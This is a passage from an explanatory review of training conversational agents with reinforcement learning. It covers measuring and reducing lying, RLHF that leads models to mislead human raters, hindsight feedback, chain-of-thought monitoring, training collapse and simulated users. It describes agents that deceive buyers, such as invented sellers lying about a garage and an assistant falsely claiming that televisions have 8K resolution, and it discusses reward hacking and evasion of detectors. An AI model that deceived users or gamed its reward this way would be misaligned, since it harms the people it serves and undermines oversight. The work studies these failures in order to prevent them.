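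| Judge's verdict, business, SFT | 52% | 77% |
| Judge's verdict, business, DPO | 55% | 59% |

Honest SFT on the final action lowered lying by 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 18). The reward came from the action and did not use the judge, so the judge could serve as a separate check. The result is evidence that training can change behaviour beyond the score it uses.

Training on the judge's own verdict addresses the dispute more directly but doesn't settle it. When the agent was trained toward honesty, lying fell by only one or two points, which is well within chance, so the experiment can't show whether a large improvement on a trained measure would be genuine.

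Training the agent toward the company's preferred outcome did not clearly increase lying. This is weak evidence that such training is safe, because the untrained agent reached that outcome in only 10% of conversations, which left few successful examples to learn from. When training rewarded honesty instead, 49% of conversations earned the reward.

SFT on the judge's verdict raised the success rate of lies from 41% to about 77% whichever direction the reward favoured, so an honest reward evidently didn't prevent this. The paper therefore attributes the rise to fine-tuning on these conversations rather than to the reward's direction. But other models rarely lie without an incentive, and the wide intervals suggest that these success rates are also based on few lies. For business-directed SFT, the interval for the increase is 11 to 63 percentage points.

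Four of the study's 34 comparisons with untrained models have intervals that exclude zero. Even if training changed nothing, one or two would do so by chance. Repeating the study with more conversations would be more informative than closely examining the individual differences.

A separate arm did use online GRPO, but 50 training steps moved the rate of lying by only two points in each direction. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, lied slightly less after honest training and slightly more after business training, but the intervals were too wide to confirm either change.

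### Fewer lies can still mislead more people

The share of buyers deceived is the rate of lying multiplied by the rate at which lies succeed. Suppose a sales agent lies to 20% of buyers and 40% of its lies succeed, so it deceives 8% of buyers. After training, it lies to only 12%, but 77% of its lies succeed, so it deceives 9.2%. A report that counted only lies would show a 40% drop in lying and miss the increase in buyers deceived.

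The figures from KnownLieBench can't be combined in this way, because the table's lying rates come from conversations with the business incentive and its success rates from conversations without it. In the conversations with the incentive, none of the trained agents clearly changed customers' detection of lies.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already looked for a similar effect in single answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The last column below covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

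| Task and source of the training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues concluded that standard training had made errors harder for people to spot. After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

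That conclusion is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far these experiments demonstrate the effect.

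*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) also became more common.

### Asking again after the purchase

A rating given at the end of a conversation partly measures what the user expects to happen, and the agent can influence that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which collects feedback after showing the evaluator a simulated consequence.

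The difference lies in where the evaluator's picture of the world comes from:

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid \text{conversation})}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s)].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user from there, and $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation. $P_W$ is a separate model's estimate of the facts, made without reading the conversation. The agent can raise $V_{\text{before}}$ by making the user too optimistic, but it can affect $V_{\text{after}}$ only through what the user then decides to do.

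In the main test, a shopping assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a feature they need. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid. A language model supplied the feedback during training. With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although neither did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and utility rose.

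Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people.

| Average result with people | Immediate feedback in training | Hindsight feedback in training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A designer shouldn't rely on satisfaction alone. In the first row, the assistants' satisfaction ratings differ by 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, so people's immediate ratings did not show that one assistant was giving much worse advice. The difference was visible in true utility, which was not part of either assistant's reward.

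This is better evidence than another simulation, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios. People in the same scenario with the same assistant also read replies from the same prewritten set, so their results aren't fully independent. The very small p-values, such as $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for true utility, therefore overstate the certainty.

The improvement also extended to tests unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of safety tests, the average score for avoiding hallucinations was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, improved only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667. These results suggest that training on a better signal can change an agent's behaviour beyond the task it was trained on.

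RLHS can be reconciled with the MONA loan experiment, in which showing the overseer a later decision brought reward hacking back. The agent's wording could influence that decision, whereas an assistant's wording can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. RLHS still leaves some room for influence because the evaluator reads the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming assistant might receive a better rating for the same bad purchase.

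### Evidence kept out of the reward

Training against a detector can make an agent more honest or better at evading the detector. Some developers therefore keep certain evidence out of the reward.

One candidate for an independent check is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this text may contain signs of intended misbehaviour that the training reward discourages in the answer. OpenAI's practice is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score its models in training, but it has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some training of recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A developer who wants to keep the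 check independent therefore has to verify that the graders can't see the reasoning.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, but changes in it are hard to interpret. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model and newer post-training. Sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold in the newer model, but the share of internal components involved in both sycophancy and lying barely changed. Intervening on the mechanism that sycophancy and lying share had a larger effect in the newer model (27 percentage points, against 10.5 in the older one).

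The result is compatible with a real improvement in behaviour. The paper describes the surviving part as the one that detects errors, and an honest model also needs to detect a user's error before it can correct it. The result could also mean that training suppressed the behaviour and left its cause in place, and it doesn't show whether the improvement would last under new kinds of pressure.

### Testing the trained seller

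For the invented house sale, a convincing test needs at least one measure that was not part of the reward. If training penalises belief misalignment, the designer could compare the seller's statements with the floor plan and check whether buyers who visit the house regret the trip. The designer should also test the seller with and without a strong incentive to lie, because an agent that is honest when nothing is at stake may not be when telling the truth would lose it a viewing.

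The judge that evaluates the agent should be a different model from the one used in training. In KnownLieBench's experiments with SFT and DPO on the judge's verdict, GPT-5.1 both graded the training conversations and evaluated the results. When Claude Haiku 4.5 regraded a sample of the benchmark's other conversations, its estimates of the lying rate differed from GPT-5.1's by 6.8 points on average and by up to 16. A consistent difference would cancel when comparing lying rates before and after training, but a drop of 11 points would be more convincing if it showed up with both judges.

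How often lies succeed also depends on the customer. In KnownLieBench, the customer's initial trust hardly changed how often agents lied. But among the 11 models that lied often enough for a useful comparison, lies under the business incentive succeeded about 18% of the time with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. A success rate measured with one simulated customer may therefore be a poor guide to how often lies would succeed with others.

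A safety measure should count lies, omissions and successful lies separately. Suppose 100 buyers ask each of three sellers about the garage, and buyers who catch a lie learn the truth.

| Seller (invented) | Lies | Successful lies | Evasions | Admissions | Buyers left without the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| After training, version A | 10 | 8 | 80 | 10 | 88 |
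| After training, version B | 10 | 4 | 20 | 70 | 24 |

Both versions halve the number of lies, but A leaves far more buyers uninformed than the original seller did. KnownLieBench's lie count would also miss this difference, because its judge doesn't treat omission as a lie. The benchmark records whether the agent disclosed what the customer was entitled to know, but the training study's results don't include this figure, so we can't tell how much of the drop in lying after honest SFT came from agents telling customers the truth and how much from agents leaving it out.

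Success rates become harder to measure as lying becomes rarer. A ten-point difference near 50% reaches twice its standard error only when each seller has told about 200 lies, which takes about 4,000 conversations each if they lie in 5% of them.

Finally, people should evaluate the agent after training, because a judge that agreed with people before training may not agree with them afterward. People's ratings need checking too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal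 halved, yet the usual accuracy test hardly changed, so that test can miss a large loss of signal.

For the house sale, a factual question avoids some of these problems. After the conversation, the designer can ask each buyer whether the house has a garage and compare the answer with the floor plan. The buyer doesn't have to judge whether the seller was honest.

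## Training collapse, language drift and simulated users

Training can fail even when the reward measures exactly what the designer wants. The agent may settle into a routine and stop improving, or its language may drift from normal usage. It may drag conversations out or end them too soon. An agent trained with a simulated user may learn to succeed only with that simulator.

### Settling into a routine

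*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments: Bandit, the Sokoban puzzle, the FrozenLake grid and the WebShop online shop. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options named after professions, such as a teacher and an engineer. One option is safe, and the other is riskier but can give a higher reward. Each round of training used 128 rollouts, 16 from each of eight starting points.

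In Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then got much worse. Early in training on Bandit, they reasoned in varied ways about what the professions implied, but later they wrote nearly the same text every time. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. A line of reasoning that happens to earn a reward becomes more likely, so the next batch contains more copies of it and fewer alternatives to compare it with. The WebShop agents didn't collapse, probably because the model already did well there before training.

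In FrozenLake with PPO, the spread of rewards among rollouts fell sharply at step 40, which gave some warning before the average reward collapsed at step 90. The size of the gradient also spiked at step 90, with similar spikes at step 110 in Sokoban and step 170 in Bandit. Training was unlikely to recover after a spike.

A falling spread is an ambiguous sign, because an agent that always succeeds has no spread either. The FrozenLake agent was near its best when the spread fell. In Bandit, average reward kept rising for about 50 steps after the spread reached its lowest point. A designer has to read some rollouts to tell whether the agent has mastered the task or is only repeating itself.

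The main remedy is to rank the starting points by how much their rollouts' rewards vary and train only on the most variable ones. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. Using each batch for a single update also worked better than reusing it for five or ten.

### Varied wording, same reasoning

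Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's output is, to catch this kind of repetition. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, describe a failure that entropy misses. Suppose that before each answer, the invented seller privately writes a few sentences about weighing the buyer's needs. The wording differs every time, but the sentences it writes about the garage would fit a question about the roof equally well. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse. If $X$ is what the agent has read and $Z$ is its reasoning, then

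$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Developers usually track $H(Z \mid X)$, which measures how varied the reasoning is for a given input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and it can fall to zero while $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high.

To estimate this dependence, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning after each input in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, the probability should usually be highest after the input that produced it. With 64 inputs, purely templated reasoning would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. In training, the match rate fell before task performance did. Across training runs, one measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. This correlation makes the measure useful as a warning sign, but it is too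 weak to predict how well a particular agent will do.

Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute the collapse to the relative strength of the terms in each update. When a group's rewards hardly differ, the task reward has little influence. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) have about the same strength on every input, so they dominate the update. To test this, the researchers sorted the inputs by reward variance and trained four agents, each on a different quarter. Agents trained on lower-variance inputs performed worse, and their reasoning depended less on the input.

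The remedy is a filter that keeps the most variable inputs until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, it raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. With GRPO, success in Sokoban rose from 12.1% to 21.1%, but success in FrozenLake fell from 70.9% to 67.9%. The filter also reduced the time per update in Sokoban by 26% to 41%, because it left fewer rollouts for the gradient calculation.

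Neither team tested its filter on conversations with people, where it may work less well. In FrozenLake, the filter lost its advantage once the environment's randomness reached 80%. In the invented house sale, only 5% of the variance in the return comes from the seller's answer about the garage. A buyer who decides by tossing a coin produces the highest possible variance, so the filter would keep that buyer even though the seller learns nothing from the outcome.

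### Keeping the language natural

A reward based only on success gives two messages the same score if they lead to the same number of viewings, even if one is barely grammatical. The policy can then drift towards the less grammatical one, as Lewis and colleagues' negotiators began to do. The warning sign is a steady rise in the agent's perplexity on human text or in its KL divergence from the starting model.

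The usual remedy is the KL penalty, also called KL control in this role. Jaques and colleagues brought it to open-ended dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained chatbots on stored conversations and penalised them for diverging from a pretrained language model.

The formula for the best policy under the penalty shows how this works. For two possible messages $a$ and $a'$,

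$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a' \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s)}\; e^{(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))/\beta}.$$

If both messages have the same value, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the policy as under the reference model, so the natural one remains more likely. If an odd message is a million times less likely than a natural one under the reference model, it needs $\beta \ln 10^6 \approx 13.8\beta$ more reward to become equally likely under the policy. That is 1.38 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is impossible when a viewing is worth 1, but only 0.14 at $\beta = 0.01$.

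The penalty also discourages useful messages that the reference model rarely writes. In the invented sale, asking what the garage is for leads to a viewing 90% of the time, while lying leads to one 80% of the time. If the reference model asks the question only a thousandth as often as it lies, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy asks it less than 0.3% as often as it lies. At $\beta = 0.01$ the best policy asks it 22 times as often as it lies, but the weaker penalty protects less against drift.

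In *RAGEN*, removing the KL penalty raised success and kept training stable for longer. *RAGEN-2* found that a stronger penalty mainly held the policy near its starting point without making its reasoning depend more on the input. These results are weak evidence about whether a customer-service agent could do without the penalty, because a Sokoban puzzle has no reader who could be put off by the agent's language.

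### Stalling, hurrying and giving up

Discounts and per-turn penalties both make the return depend on how long a conversation lasts, but they can have opposite effects when the conversation is going badly. Suppose the hypothetical seller can end the conversation now without a viewing, or continue for five more turns with a 20% chance of getting one.

| Reward (invented) | End now | Continue for five turns | Better choice |
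|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a viewing, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | +0.15 | Continue |
| 1 for a viewing, charge of 0.05 per turn | 0 | −0.05 | End |
| 1 for a viewing, −1 for failure, discount factor 0.95 | −1 | −0.46 | Continue |

With the first reward, a discount never makes giving up the better choice, because trying can't lower the seller's return. A penalty for each turn can make giving up better, as in the early telephone systems. The third reward encourages stalling, because five turns of small talk would reduce the penalty for failure from 1 to 0.77 even if there were no chance of a viewing.

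Discounting can also discourage useful questions. If asking about the garage adds one turn to the conversation, asking is worth $0.9\gamma$, while lying is worth 0.8. The seller therefore does better by lying when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below about 0.89.

The loss function can favour long or short conversations even when the reward doesn't penalise length. Wang, Wang and colleagues divide each rollout's loss by its number of tokens. If a failed conversation of 200 tokens and another of 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token in the longer one is penalised a fifth as much. An agent that often fails can therefore drift towards long failed conversations. Among successful conversations, tokens in the shorter ones are reinforced more strongly.

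Gao and colleagues average over turns in their customer-service training, so a message in a ten-turn conversation counts 40% as much as one in a four-turn conversation. Dividing instead by the number of tokens in the whole batch gives every token equal weight, but long conversations then have more influence on the update.

The best evidence on length concerns the agent's private reasoning. In *RAGEN*'s Sokoban runs, this reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps, despite a small penalty for leaving out the required format. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward for the final result is the same whether the agent reasoned soundly or succeeded by lucky trial and error. *RAGEN-2* treats shrinking reasoning as a sign of template collapse, but reasoning got shorter in all eight of its plotted runs, including a Sokoban run with the filter on. Shorter reasoning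 alone is therefore weak evidence that training has gone wrong.

### Why train on simulated users at all

Reinforcement learning needs more conversations than most designers could arrange with people. Training in *RAGEN* runs for 100 to 200 rounds of 128 rollouts each, or 12,800 to 25,600 rollouts in total. Simulation also spares people from dealing with an undertrained agent, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the invented seller practised on 25,600 real buyers and kept lying to 20% of them, it would lie to about 5,000 people during training.

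A designer can restart conversations, as REFUEL does, or change one detail of a simulated user and leave everything else the same. But in *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) couldn't fix their simulated user's random choices, so repeated tests of the same agent gave different results.

### An easy customer

A simulated user that is too trusting can teach an agent the opposite of what works with real people. Suppose the simulated buyer believes the lie about the garage, but half of the real buyers who would have come to a viewing lose interest after checking the photographs. The lie then leads to a viewing 80% of the time in simulation and 40% of the time in reality. Its advantage is +0.2 in simulation but −0.12 with real buyers, so training in simulation reinforces the answer that works worst with real buyers.

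In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how simulated customers differ from real people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests from a customer played by a language model, and had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, varied less, and tended to give all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, the simulators often changed course quietly where people would have objected. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

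A realism index from 0 to 100 combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. The best of 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

Simulated ratings were also too high. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18%. This matters for designs such as Gao and colleagues', where the simulated customer's satisfaction is the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which would cancel the error if every rating were too high by the same amount, but not if ratings were too high only when the agent made mistakes.

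*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulated users were more polite and more likely to ask questions. It also examined whether simulators represent some groups better than others. If they do, an agent trained on them could work best for the groups they imitate well.

Agents can exploit a predictable simulated user more easily, and the high training rewards that result can be mistaken for success. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents against a simulated user at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much the user's replies vary. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards, and did so sooner. After also testing the agents with a second simulator, *LOGIGEN* attributes this to over-optimisation and recommends more varied simulated users.

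### Models trained to play the user

Most simulated users are assistants told to act as a customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) that assistants are poor at this because they are trained to be helpful and orderly. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it tried to answer in 61% of cases.

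Their alternative, UserLM-8b, was trained on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Its training included a short summary of what each user wanted, so a designer can give it a goal. It tried to answer its own question in only 6% of cases, and it was much better than assistants at ending a conversation where a real user had ended it.

GPT-4o solved 74.6% of maths and programming conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. However, UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the information it needed (about 76%, compared with 85% when GPT-4o played the user) and far more often added demands that weren't in the original task. No people worked through the same tasks, so the experiment can't show how much of the 17-point drop would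 occur with real users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored UserLM-8b at 62.0 on their realism index and GPT-4o at 71.2. UserLM-8b had learned from people's chats with ChatGPT, but the index measured realism in customer service conversations. A simulator's realism can therefore be specific to the kind of conversation it learned from.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, trained a simulator for one particular service, the mental health chatbot Ash. They first trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate up to 160,000 real users' sessions. This made its users behave realistically but repeat common phrases. A second model, the discriminator, then learned to estimate after each user message the probability $p_t$ that the session was real. Each simulated message received the score

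$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}},$$

which is positive if the message made the session look more real. For the two lowest-scoring messages in a session, the simulator wrote eight alternatives, and DPO trained it to prefer convincing messages to unconvincing ones. The researchers then trained a new discriminator on the improved simulator and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

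| Simulator | Staff who picked out the real session | Correlation with real failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67% | 0.53 |
| DIAL, round 1 | 64% | 0.69 |
| DIAL, round 2 | 56% | 0.82 |
| DIAL, round 3 | 55% | 0.78 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column. The second column compares how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes with simulated users and with real ones. This comparison is more relevant to training than whether the simulator sounds human. With only 14 versions, the 95% interval around 0.82 runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.94. Llama-3.3-70B, given instructions but no special training, reached 0.63, so imitation alone gave no clear improvement on this measure. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues haven't yet trained a chatbot against their simulator. They warn that others could use realistic simulators to train systems that manipulate vulnerable people.

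A simulated user can sound human without responding as a particular person would. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards simulators for seeming human. Given only a description of the user's persona, the simulator seemed about as human as it did with fuller information about the user, but its replies were less similar to what the user had written. A simulated buyer could likewise sound natural but believe the seller too easily.

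### From one simulator to another

Bao and colleagues tested what happens when users leave things out. They randomly replaced sentences in a cooperative simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]". In the hardest setting, each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced. They didn't tell the simulated user which sentences the agent had missed. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO succeeded on τ²-bench (retail customer service) and ToolWOZ (travel and restaurant bookings).

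| Agent | τ²-bench, clear user | τ²-bench, masked user | ToolWOZ, clear user | ToolWOZ, masked user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Trained with the clear user | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Trained with the masked user | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

The agent trained with the clear user scored 12.7 points lower on τ²-bench and 10.9 lower on ToolWOZ with the masked user than with the clear one. The untrained agent's scores also fell, by 14.7 and 8.3 points, so much of the drop reflects a harder task. The improvement from training is a better measure of transfer, and most of it carried over to the masked user. On τ²-bench, training with the clear user added 7.2 points with that user and 9.2 with the masked one. On ToolWOZ, it added 8.2 and 5.6.

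Practising with the masked user didn't help agents serve it better, and neither did telling them to ask more questions. Agents given that instruction asked questions five times as often after a masked reply, but success changed by less than two points, and they often failed to recognise what was missing.

Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, makes the agent keep a hidden note of what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has already tried. The note also helps with credit assignment, because STAGPO can match turns whose notes describe the same situation, while GiGPO requires identical states. By the end of training, 48% of turns had a match. With masked users on ToolWOZ, STAGPO raised success from 72.0% with GRPO to 76.8% for a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger model. Three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the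 4.8-point gain for the smaller model could be due to chance.

Changing the simulator used in training can improve an agent's results with other simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 with a model trained to simulate users, then tested the agents with nine user models that had not been used to train either agent. The average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5, and scores improved with all nine. This is good evidence that the agent hadn't merely adapted to one simulator, but all nine test users were models rather than people.

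### From simulators to people

Suh and colleagues tested most directly whether training with simulated users carries over to real people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model after training on real users' messages. Then 283 people talked to the assistants and chose between them.

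The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time (both ±3.8 points).

Language models judged further comparisons on WildBench, a set of real requests to chatbots. Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personas made it more useful, but not as useful as training it on real users did. A larger model helped only the simulator trained on real users. When that simulator grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the win rate of the assistant trained with it rose from 68.4% to 75.0% against the untrained assistant.

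The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no significant difference for maths and programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and programming depends mainly on solving the problem and less on how the assistant deals with the user. By that reasoning, a realistic simulator should matter a great deal for the house sale, where the reward depends on how a buyer reacts.

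Simulated training also carried over to people in Liang and colleagues' hindsight experiment, where the reward was hard to influence through conversation.

Testing an agent on a simulator it hasn't trained with is an inexpensive way to catch some failures before recruiting human testers. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing ones. This pattern matched people's preferences.
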